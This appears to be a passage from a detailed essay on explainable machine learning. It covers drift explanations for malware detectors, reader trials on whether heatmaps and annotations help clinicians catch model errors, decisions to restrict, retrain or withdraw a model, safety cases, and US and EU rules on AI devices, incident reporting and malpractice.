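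One of CADE's explanations was for a sample of FakeDoc, a malware family that the researchers had kept out of the training data. The closest known family was GingerMaster. Many of the features in the explanation involved reading, writing and sending text messages, which fits reports that FakeDoc signs its victims up to paid text services. These features show how the sample differs from GingerMaster, but not why a classifier would confuse the two, because CADE explains distances in its own network and not the classifier's decision.

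CADE also did well on a security company's Windows malware. After training on ten families, it had an F1 score of 0.95 and detected 153 of 160 new families. With 15 training families, the score fell to 0.87, mainly because CADE flagged new variants of known families. These counted as false alarms in the test, although an analyst might well want to see them.

### Explaining drift in 2025 and 2026

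Later methods try to describe the change in a form analysts can read. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) represents each family by rules about the values of its features and measures how far the rules have moved, so an analyst can see which feature changed. Across six families, the method correctly identified whether a family had drifted in 92.08% of tests, though it was wrong in 22.5% of the tests on the DCRat family. It must be given each sample's family beforehand and cannot detect drift in a new family. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes an Android system that explains drift through named behaviours, and related work that applies integrated gradients to a drift score.

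*ADAPT* (2025) points out that harmless software also changes. A new version of an accounting program, for example, can set off a false alarm. The paper distinguishes a change in how common features are from a change in what they imply about the class. If many companies begin to compress their programs, compressed files become more common. If malware authors also stop compressing theirs, compression no longer suggests malware. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) looks for drift in the data alone, because up-to-date labels are scarce. This can show that programs have changed, but an analyst still needs labels to find out whether the detector's answers are now wrong.

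To improve detection, *Trident* combines language models with records of how programs behave. A language model can also turn an alert and a list of features into a paragraph for an analyst, but the fluent text is not evidence about the detector. If the language model did not make the classification, it may cite something that the detector never received. As with written reasons in medicine, an analyst can test the explanation by changing the feature it cites and running the detector again.

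### What an explained false alarm can tell an analyst

Suppose that a detector classifies a company's backup program as malicious with a confidence of 0.98, and integrated gradients gives the highest score to the program's compression. The developer builds the same program without compression, and the confidence falls to 0.30. The analyst can conclude that compression was a cause of this alarm. (The rebuilt version has to do the same job, or the change in behaviour could be the cause.)

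An explanation of why a detector flagged a program does not show that the program is harmless, even if the detector's reason was bad. For example, a detector can correctly flag a malicious Android app because the app has no link to Google Play. Before dismissing an alarm, the analyst has to establish separately that the program is harmless, such as by checking where the file came from and running it on an isolated machine.

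One misclassified program also does not establish that the detector tends to misclassify similar ones. Even if compressed programs do set off more false alarms, the analyst would have to check how much malware the detector would miss if it ignored compression. Some explanations will not even suggest a group of programs to check. *The Beautiful Lies of Machine Learning in Security*, an opinion piece in Dark Reading, argues that the features behind a decision are often unhelpful to analysts because training selects them for predictive power, not for their relevance to an investigation.

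### Why missed attacks are harder to study

Analysts have plenty of false alarms to examine, since most alarms are false when attacks are rare. A missed attack produces no alarm, so someone has to discover it another way. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that true labels for malware typically arrive after a significant delay. By then the detector may have changed, and the missed attacks that have been discovered may differ from those still undiscovered.

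Explanation methods also work less well when a detector labels an app harmless. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA need altered copies of the app that receive the opposite label. Deleting features from a malicious app often makes it look harmless, but deleting features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. With one Android detector, Warnecke and colleagues could get at least 5% of the altered copies to change class for only 31% of the harmless apps. For many of the others, the explanation was empty. A malicious app misclassified as harmless is likely to cause the same problem.

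Integrated gradients and LRP still produce an explanation when a detector misses an attack, but the cause may be something the input lacks. If a detector recognises an attack only by its long connections, an attack with short ones has no suspicious feature to highlight. Comparing it with a similar attack that the detector caught would be more informative. Researchers can create such pairs, as Jacobs and colleagues did with Heartbleed, but only for the variations they think of, and attackers keep looking for others.

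## Whether explanations help people catch a model's errors

Most people who use a network's answers have no time to investigate them the way an analyst does when rebuilding a program to see whether an alarm disappears. A doctor, a security analyst or a commander sees an answer, perhaps with a heatmap or a few written reasons, and has to accept or reject it. Regulators have hoped that explanations will help them decide. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the FDA asks developers in its guidance to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

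### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is following a model when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. An explanation can reduce one and increase the other, and overall accuracy hides this. Suppose that a radiologist answers yes or no on 100 scans with the help of a model that is right on 80 of them (the numbers are invented):

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
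|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right | 68 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Follows the model when it is wrong | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Correct answers | 76 of 100 | 79 of 100 |

Accuracy rises by three points, but the radiologist now catches only five of the model's 20 errors instead of eight.

To test whether explanations help people catch a model's errors, a study has to include cases the model gets wrong and report them separately. It also needs people to answer some cases without the model, because someone who agrees with a wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone. And it has to compare explained answers with unexplained ones, or the benefit of seeing the model's answer will look like a benefit of the explanation. Many studies do not meet all three requirements. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example,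 all the advice was correct, so the experiment could not detect over-reliance.

### Heatmaps from a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known trial, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They assessed two patients without a model, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

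| Help from AI | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have lowered accuracy slightly further or recovered more than half of the loss, but they almost certainly did not recover all of it.

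The model's bias should have been unusually easy to spot in these heatmaps. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older, and its maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The University of Michigan shows such a map for a patient who did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it. To benefit from the map, a clinician has to know that a network can use the wrong evidence and that highlighted bones are a sign of this. Without similar knowledge, a ward doctor might assume that a highlighted corner of the hip patient's film contained a relevant finding, whereas an engineer would recognise a shortcut.

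Specialists also follow a model's wrong answers. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study on mammograms, radiologists made the right diagnosis 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and a wrong one 72% of the time when the suggestion was incorrect. They often consulted the heatmap, in many cases before looking at the suggestion, but their errors did not differ significantly between the experimental groups.

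### Annotated scans of brain bleeds

A trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 had more favourable results. An earlier version, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), describes the design. Each participant looked for bleeding in the same 50 head CT scans in three sessions, once alone, once with the AI's answer, and once with the answer and annotations on the scan. According to the published figures in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers took part, and the AI was wrong on 20% of the scans.

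When the AI was right, annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with reading the scans alone. For example, a reader who was right on 80% of scans alone would be right on about 88% with this advice. Much of that gain could come from the AI's answer rather than the annotations, but Gaube and colleagues also found that the annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that showed a bleed. The odds ratio covers only correct advice, so it does not show whether the annotations helped readers reject the AI's ten wrong answers.

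The researchers conclude that, across the whole trial, rejecting correct advice did more damage than following incorrect advice. The AI's error rate may be part of the reason. With 40 right answers and ten wrong ones, a reader has four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to follow incorrect advice. Someone who rejects 10% of the right answers and follows 30% of the wrong ones makes four mistakes by rejecting and three by following. If the AI were wrong on half of the 50 scans, the same person would average 2.5 mistakes by rejecting and 7.5 by following. So if a hospital's model began to fail after a change of scanner, the hospital could not assume that rejecting correct advice was still the bigger problem.

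*Calibrating Reliance* reports a similar finding from simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee MRI and heart recordings. The professionals answered first and then saw the AI's advice, which raised their average accuracy by two percentage points. Under-reliance was again more common and more damaging than over-reliance.

Unlike the heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' trial, annotations can also be checked by a reader who knows nothing about neural networks. If the software marks a spot as blood, a radiologist can look at the spot and decide whether it is blood. That should help with false positives, but when the software misses a bleed, there is no annotation to check.

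### Liking a heatmap and deciding better

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical image models. The results were much better for opinions than for safety:

| What the study measured | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in practice, mostly by ratings | 22 | 20 |
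| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Whether explanations stop people accepting wrong answers | 6 | 2 |

Even the 23 positive results for decisions are partly misleading, because some of the gains came from the AI's answer rather than the explanation. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRIs with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% when they also had a heatmap. The review counts this study as positive, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes neurosurgeons made to their answers because of the heatmaps were wrong.

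Other careful studies of heatmaps were no more encouraging. When 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions and Grad-CAM maps during their ordinary work, they did not change their diagnoses. In a study of 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy. The review also cites an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance, with or without numerical attributes. The researchers designed those explanations by hand, so the experiment tested how people respond to heatmaps, not how well software generates them. In another study, eye-tracking showed that physicians paid no more attention to the explanation when the advice was unsafe.

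People are poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. In one study, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood the AI's output. If a hospital chose its software by asking doctors which heatmaps they liked, it would be measuring plausibility, which on this evidence is a poor guide to whether the doctors will catch errors.

Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations that show examples, such as similar past cases or counterfactuals, and in those that name medical concepts. They suggest that examples make clinicians compare alternatives instead of just looking at a coloured region. In one study, similar cases raised the accuracy of 16 readers from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, seeing evidence both for and against a diagnosis made ten clinicians more accurate and their trust in the model more appropriate. For prostate MRI, ten radiologists rated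 heatmaps poorly, and seven who worked with concepts scored the scans more accurately.

The evidence for preferring examples and concepts to heatmaps is weaker than the review's conclusion suggests. In its largest study of examples, 118 participants preferred counterfactual images to heatmaps from LIME and LRP, but they were not experts, and the review lists advantages in understanding, trust and satisfaction, not in catching errors. The largest study of concepts, at six hospitals, mainly measured whether 46 clinicians found the explanations useful. There is also contrary evidence, in which six clinicians became more confident in both right and wrong predictions when they saw concept scores and prototypes (typical examples that the network has learned). The review discusses this result among the failures of heatmaps, although it is evidence against examples and concepts.

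Averages can also hide differences between users. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues gave ten sonographers a model that estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image. Its predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. When the model also showed prototypes, some sonographers did worse than with the prediction alone.

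### Physicians who could see the outcomes

Even if explanations are unreliable, experience might teach users when to distrust a model. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. An AI labelled each of 60 fictitious patients as highly or poorly sensitive to a new drug. The labels were meaningless, and the AI gave no explanations for them. After deciding whether to treat a patient, the physician immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

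| | Drug that works | Drug that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| Share treated, "high" and "low" label | 89% and 56% | 78% and 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "high" and "low" label | 69.5 and 51 | 67.6 and 47.2 |
| Correct judgement for both labels (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |

With the useless drug, a typical physician treated about 11 of the 30 patients with the "low" label and would have seen about eight of them recover. About 13 of the 19 untreated patients would also have recovered. Although these recovery rates were about the same, the physicians judged the drug moderately effective for patients with the "low" label and even more effective for those with the "high" label. With the drug that worked, they judged its effectiveness nearly correctly for patients with the "low" label but overestimated it for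 those with the "high" label.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the label may have been reasonable, since the disease was invented and nobody had told the physicians whether the AI had passed any tests. The physicians also had no patient histories. The experiments had no group with labels from another source, so they cannot show that the physicians deferred because the labels came from an AI. In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human colleague, which suggests that the source may matter little. Still, the physicians in the drug experiments received feedback within seconds, which doctors on a ward seldom do.

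### Soldiers and security analysts

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, in which university and company teams built systems and tested them on people. In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's managers reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could cancel the benefit. The managers also reported that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, while the trials with doctors suggest the opposite. But most participants did the experiments online without supervision, so the results may not apply to a trained operator with minutes to decide on a strike.

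The October 2026 article *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* argues that under time pressure, an explanation can fix an operator's attention on the model's assessment of the situation, making errors harder to notice. Staff reportedly relied too much on the Maven system before the Minab school strike, but this does not show whether an explanation would have made them more or less careful.

Security analysts face a different mix of errors. In the earlier example of a network monitor, about 1,000 of 1,020 alarms were false. An analyst who dismissed every alarm would be right 98% of the time and would miss every attack. A study of whether explanations help these analysts would need a realistic share of false alarms and would have to report how many of the 20 real alarms they dismissed. The medical trials used far more balanced sets of cases, so it is unclear whether their results apply to security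 teams.

### Why the results differ

Whether explanations help people catch a model's errors depends a good deal on how much effort they take to check. According to *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures*, an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they were simpler than the task, or when people earned money for correct decisions. They did not help on hard tasks when the explanations were equally hard. The effort also varies in radiology, where a radiologist can check a mark on a suspected bleed at a glance but needs knowledge of machine learning to interpret a heatmap over the bones.

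Wording can have a similar effect. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared explanations that language models wrote for radiologists (summarised in *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*). Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. When a language model explained the AI's answer, the public became more accurate if the answer was right and less accurate if it was wrong. The physicians benefited either way. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that members of the public found vague explanations more convincing, and that those who did worst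 without help deferred most to the AI. Expertise may not fully explain the difference between the groups, because the public judged whether a mole was cancerous, while the physicians listed possible skin diseases.

Zewe also reports that the physicians did best with the prediction alone. Digital Health Insights notes that this difference was not statistically significant, and that the explanations brought the physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy. This could be valuable even if accuracy doesn't improve, since a doctor who knows when to doubt a diagnosis can order another test.

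**Error rate.** The same human response can be a net benefit with a good model and a net harm with a poor one. If a model's hidden bias affects a share s of cases, the average change in accuracy is

(1 − s) × gain − s × loss

which falls to zero at s = gain / (gain + loss). With Jabbour and colleagues' averages, that is 2.9/(2.9 + 11.3), or about 20% of cases, without heatmaps and 4.4/(4.4 + 9.1), or about 33%, with them. Taken at face value, the heatmaps make a biased model safer to use, although the confidence intervals are too wide for a hospital to plan on this.

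Xu and colleagues found that both groups did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. Cabitza (2023) found higher diagnostic accuracy when the AI's answer came first. Both results can hold if most of the AI's answers are right, because deferring to it then helps more often than it hurts. A hospital that mainly wants to catch the model's errors should ask doctors to commit to a diagnosis first, though they may then reject more of its correct answers.

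Telling people how often a model fails may help more than explaining each answer. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images of dark and light cells with an AI that gave wrong advice on one type of image. On those images, participants made errors 29% of the time if they were told nothing about the AI's reliability, 20% if they were told it was 80% correct, and 13% if they were told it was 20% wrong, although the last two statements are equivalent. The warning did not affect performance when the advice was right. The task was simple, and a doctor under pressure may forget a warning that a volunteer has just read. But such a warning requires only a measured error rate, whereas a heatmap has to be faithful to the model and its reader has to understand it.

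## Deciding whether to keep, restrict, repair or withdraw the model

A warning about a model's error rate may make its users more careful, but the errors continue until someone changes the model or the way people use it. It is often unclear who is responsible for monitoring and correcting a model, a problem that Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls an "accountability vacuum" in clinical AI. Whoever decides can narrow the permitted use, send some cases to a person, change the threshold, retrain the network or withdraw it. They need to know where a model fails to restrict its use, and repairing it also requires knowing why it fails.

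### Restricting the use

If a fresh sample confirms that a network is wrong on 5% of bedside films and 0.05% of others, a hospital can stop using it on bedside films the same day, before anyone has found the cause. But staff must be able to recognise the excluded cases without knowing the right answer. A radar operator knows the depression angle when the radar takes an image, so a commander can bar a classifier from images taken at angles missing from its training data. A rule against using the classifier on images where it relies on the ground around the target would be useless, because nobody can tell which images those are.

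The hospital then has to test the rule that sorts the films and how accurately people read the excluded ones, since a film that the network gets wrong may also be hard for a radiologist.

Sending flagged cases to a person makes sense if a detector flags many of the network's errors and the person corrects most of those. Suppose a network makes 100 errors, the detector flags 50 of them and radiologists correct 35 of those. That leaves 65 errors, plus any right answers the radiologists change to wrong ones. The retest therefore has to cover the network, the detector and the radiologists together, at a normal workload.

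In breast screening, the same choice is which examinations software can clear without a radiologist. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* plots the share of examinations that software could clear against the false omission rate, the share of cleared examinations in which cancer was present. It also shows how this trade-off would change if radiologists found 10% to 70% more cancers in the examinations they still read. A clinic would have to measure that gain before relying on it.

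### Changing the threshold or the network

Changing the threshold is the right remedy when the model still scores sick patients above healthy ones but the threshold is in the wrong place. The chest X-ray network that Chapagai and colleagues tested at Stanford had this problem. Changing the threshold is a poor remedy when a shortcut raises the scores of only some healthy patients. A threshold high enough to stop those false alarms also misses sick patients whose films lack the shortcut. A separate threshold for the affected group may work better, if the hospital has enough labelled cases from that group to set the threshold and separate cases to test it. Any new threshold needs rechecking when the disease becomes more or less common.

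Retraining requires the most evidence. An experiment should have shown that changing the suspected cause corrects the errors in many films, and the engineer should know what in the training data led the network to rely on it. After retraining, nearly everything needs retesting, including the overall error rates, the calibration, the threshold and any detector tuned on the old network, and earlier explanations can no longer be relied on.

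After retraining, the engineer must check for a second shortcut as well as checking that the network ignores the corner mark. On the hip patient's film, the corner mark and the raised shoulders each added 4 to the log odds of pneumonia, and everything else subtracted 4.5. If the engineer covers the corner of every training film and retrains the network, the shoulders become the easiest remaining sign of a bedside film. The new network might add 8 for the shoulders, which would bring the patient's log odds back to 3.5. The netUnicorn researchers saw this happen when their retrained traffic classifiers switched from one shortcut to another. Retraining can also overshoot, as when the model trained on RoentMod's edited films began to overlook second diseases.

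### When to withdraw

Withdrawal is the right choice if the error rate exceeds the limit throughout the intended use, or if nobody can identify in advance the cases the model gets wrong and no repair has passed a fresh test. The decision also depends on what would replace the model. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists found more of the cancers with the software than without it, so withdrawing it because it misses one cancer in five would have made screening worse.

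A classifier used for military strikes should be kept in use only if there is evidence that its errors stay below the limit. If nobody can collect enough verified targets to show this, the absence of a known fault doesn't justify keeping it.

### From one false alarm to a decision

Suppose that the hospital had set its limits in advance. The network may raise false alarms on at most 5% of healthy patients and miss at most 5% of patients with pneumonia, and both limits apply separately to bedside films. After the hip patient's false alarm, an engineer collects 1,000 new bedside films with checked labels (all the numbers are invented):

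| Version of the network | False alarms on 400 healthy patients | Missed among 600 patients with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 (12%) | 2 (0.3%) |
| Original, with the corner covered | 22 (5.5%) | 42 (7%) |
| Retrained with corners covered | 40 (10%) | 6 (1%) |
| Retrained with corners covered and more healthy bedside films | 8 (2%) | 18 (3%) |

The first row is enough to justify a restriction. Radiologists start reading bedside films without the network, which affects about one film in 100.

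Both rows come from the same films and differ only in whether the corner was covered. Covering it cuts false alarms by more than half, which confirms that the mark was a cause. But the mark also helped the network find pneumonia in the sickest patients, and the network misses 40 more of them when the mark is covered. Those misses are worse than the false alarms that covering the corner would have prevented.

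Each retrained network is tested on a new set of 1,000 films. The third row shows that the network now relies on the second shortcut. The engineer confirms this by digitally lowering the shoulders on the 40 healthy films, which removes most of the false alarms. Adding bedside films of healthy patients to the training data brings both error rates within the limits. With 95% confidence, the last network's true rates are below about 3.9% for false alarms and 4.7% for missed cases. On 10,000 other films it makes five errors, the same rate as before. The hospital lifts the restriction and keeps checking a random sample of accepted answers.

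Given the same finding, the second hospital should instead withdraw the original network until the retrained version has passed a test on the hospital's own films. Every machine there prints the mark, so the original network is likely to raise false alarms on all kinds of patients.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, note that engineers often draw it as a diagram so that others can review each step. At the top is a claim, such as that the retrained network is safe enough to flag pneumonia at this hospital if a radiologist also reads every film. Below it are the narrower claims on which it depends:

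- The error rates are within the limits for every group that matters.
- The test films are like the films the network will meet.
- Staff have found the main hazards and controlled them.
- Someone will notice if any of this stops being true.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and an error in use may show which one was false. The hip patient's X-ray undermined the second claim, because the original test had included few healthy patients X-rayed in bed.

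Engineers usually begin with hazards, or situations that put life at risk. They rate each hazard by its likelihood and severity, and write a safety requirement for any that are too dangerous. According to Jia and colleagues, this is hard for a learned network because there is no complete specification to test it against. For example, nobody can describe every way pneumonia can look on an X-ray. Developers often try to beat human performance instead, but doctors differ from one another and from day to day.

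Jia and colleagues argue that explanations can help fill this gap. If an explanation shows that predictions rest on valid clinical factors, it helps to validate the model as a whole, even where nobody has stated the requirement. Their worked example is a system that advises when to take patients off a ventilator. They conclude that explanation methods provide valuable evidence but cannot establish safety on their own.

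An explanation can also lead to a requirement that nobody had thought of. Before the investigation, the hospital had no reason to mention corner marks in its safety case. Now it can require that adding or removing a mark changes fewer than 1 answer in 1,000. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3,000 films with no changed answers. The evidence that the network meets the requirement comes from an ordinary test, so it holds even if the heatmap was wrong.

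### Explanation, validation or a readable model

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) would give explanations a smaller role. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, they argue that current methods cannot justify a decision about a single patient, because the doctor has to guess what a highlighted region means and people tend to guess in the model's favour. They would rely on thorough validation, including at hospitals that supplied no training data, and leave explanations to developers and auditors who study a model's general behaviour. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, although nobody fully understands how.

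Those who put more trust in explanations can reply that validation has passed badly flawed models. The COVID-19 detectors, for example, did almost perfectly on new films from their training sources. The best counterargument is that a proper external test exposed the problem without any heatmap. But nobody could tell from the drop in AUC what to repair, and an external test would not reveal a shortcut that also works at the new hospital.

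Ghassemi and colleagues have the stronger argument about single decisions. Heatmaps can look as sensible for false alarms as for true ones, and the reader trials give little reason to expect heatmaps to stop doctors accepting wrong answers. The group's critics are right that explanations can add something to testing when the aim is to find a model's faults. In the most convincing cases, though, the explanation only suggested which feature might be causing the errors, and an experiment that changed that feature confirmed it.

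In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, Rudin (2019) argues for using models that people can read. An explanation that matched a network everywhere could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and users do not know where. For example, one of Trustee's trees matched every answer of a traffic classifier on the test data but still gave the wrong impression of which bytes mattered. A model that people can read needs no separate explanation, and Rudin argues that it is often just as accurate for data with meaningful features. If the traffic classifier had itself been a small tree that split on the time-to-live field, an analyst could have spotted the shortcut before anyone used the classifier.

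The main objection to interpretable models is that a single pixel has no meaning. An image model has to learn features before it can combine them in a readable formula, and the learned part may be as opaque as any other network. Rudin replies that networks can compare parts of an image with typical examples, and that designers should at least try this before accepting an opaque model. That is reasonable to ask of a new system that takes patient records or traffic statistics as input, but it offers little help to a hospital that must decide this week what to do with a network it has already bought.

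### What the rules require in December 2026

In the United States, the most detailed official advice on medical AI is not binding. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft dated 7 January 2025, and it uses "should" to mean recommended, not required. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. Developers may still feel bound by the draft. The law firm Hogan Lovells writes in *AI as health care* that the FDA increasingly expects them to describe a model's design openly and monitor its performance after sale. The binding rules are the general ones for medical devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains.

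The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation, 2026/1744, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, without changing the core obligations. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. Under the Act's 2024 text, these include diagnostic networks that need an outside body's approval as medical devices. Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

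Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the US, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapon systems. As an internal order, it binds the department but gives outsiders no rights, and the department can revise it without Congress.

| Rules | On explanation | On testing, records and oversight |
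|---|---|---|
| FDA draft of 2025 | Recommends transparency towards users | Recommends risk assessment, validation and monitoring |
| US device law | No general duty to explain single answers | Requires quality management and reports of harm, and for most AI devices a review before sale |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Users must be able to interpret the output | Will require risk management, accuracy, automatic logs and human oversight |
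| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Trained operators must be able to understand the interface | Requires realistic tests, new tests after changes and human judgement over the use of force |

None of these rules requires a heatmap or a counterfactual. Article 13 of the AI Act requires information that helps to explain a system's output only "where applicable". Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that seriously affect them, but only for Annex III uses, such as decisions about public benefits. It does not cover a diagnosis by a network that is high-risk only as a medical device. The Act requires even less for malware detectors, because its duties cover safety components of critical infrastructure, and its preamble states that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components.

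US law comes closest to rewarding explanation where it excludes some software from the definition of a medical device. Software that advises doctors can avoid FDA regulation if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. But Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) says software that analyses medical images cannot qualify. A network that reads X-rays is therefore a regulated device, however well its outputs can be explained.

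The most direct request for an explanation of errors comes from guidance for reviewers rather than from law. *Best Practices and Checklist for Reviewing Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Imaging Papers* (Kline, Kitamura et al., 2025) calls for papers to include a failure analysis with "reasonable hypotheses for incorrect model predictions", but the checklist item does not mention testing them.

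The rules also affect which repairs are practical. A hospital can restrict or stop using a purchased network, but only the manufacturer can normally retrain it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA generally requires a new submission when a device needs changing after sale. A manufacturer can avoid this for planned changes by agreeing a "predetermined change control plan" with the agency beforehand. The FDA's final advice on such plans for AI devices is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A plan that allows retraining on more films of the same kind might not cover a repair for a shortcut that nobody foresaw.

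### Reporting an error

Incident reporting is compulsory, even though the FDA's AI guidance is not binding. Under US regulations (21 CFR Part 803), a manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Part 806 covers the reporting of corrections and removals made to reduce a risk to health. EU device law already requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

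These rules suit devices that break, such as pumps, better than classifiers, which are expected to make some errors. The hip patient had an extra CT scan but no serious injury, so the hospital would have no duty to report. A single false alarm within the manufacturer's published error rate may not count as a malfunction either. Evidence that a printed mark causes false alarms in a whole group of patients makes a much stronger case that the device is not working as intended, so an explanation can affect whether the manufacturer has to report.

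Reports of harm also miss many errors, because doctors often never learn that an answer was wrong. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices once they are in use.

### Doctors who overrule the model

Sending doubtful cases to a doctor also exposes that doctor to legal risk. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reports on experiments with mock jurors. In the main one, from June 2025, researchers gave more than 1,300 people two invented lawsuits against radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or signs of lung cancer (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

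In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the account did not mention AI. The figure was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and 72.9% when the AI had flagged it. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. Telling jurors about the AI's error rates helped the radiologists. For example, when the AI had also missed the bleed and jurors learned how often its negative answers were wrong, a third sided with the patient.

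The number of times a radiologist read the scan also affected whether mock jurors blamed them. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up in which a radiologist again rejected a correct AI alarm. When the radiologist had read the scan once, 75% of the jurors found them at fault, compared with 53% when they had read it twice.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, found a more limited penalty for rejecting an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose. They asked 2,808 people in the United States and Germany to rate the reasonableness of a doctor's decision from 1 to 7, in a case where the patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, US adults on average rated accepting the advice 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74. German physicians, whose colleagues serve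 as court experts, gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting it did not differ significantly. Even the lowest of these averages was above the middle of the scale, so participants did not generally regard overruling the AI as unreasonable.

Mock jurors read a short account instead of sitting through a trial, and Bettelheim reports few real precedents. In both radiology scenarios, the doctor was also wrong. A doctor who correctly rejects a false alarm is unlikely to be sued over a missed disease, but cannot be certain at the time that the alarm is false. Ordering another scan may be legally safer. If many doctors do this, having a person review a model's false alarms will prevent fewer unnecessary tests than the hospital expected.

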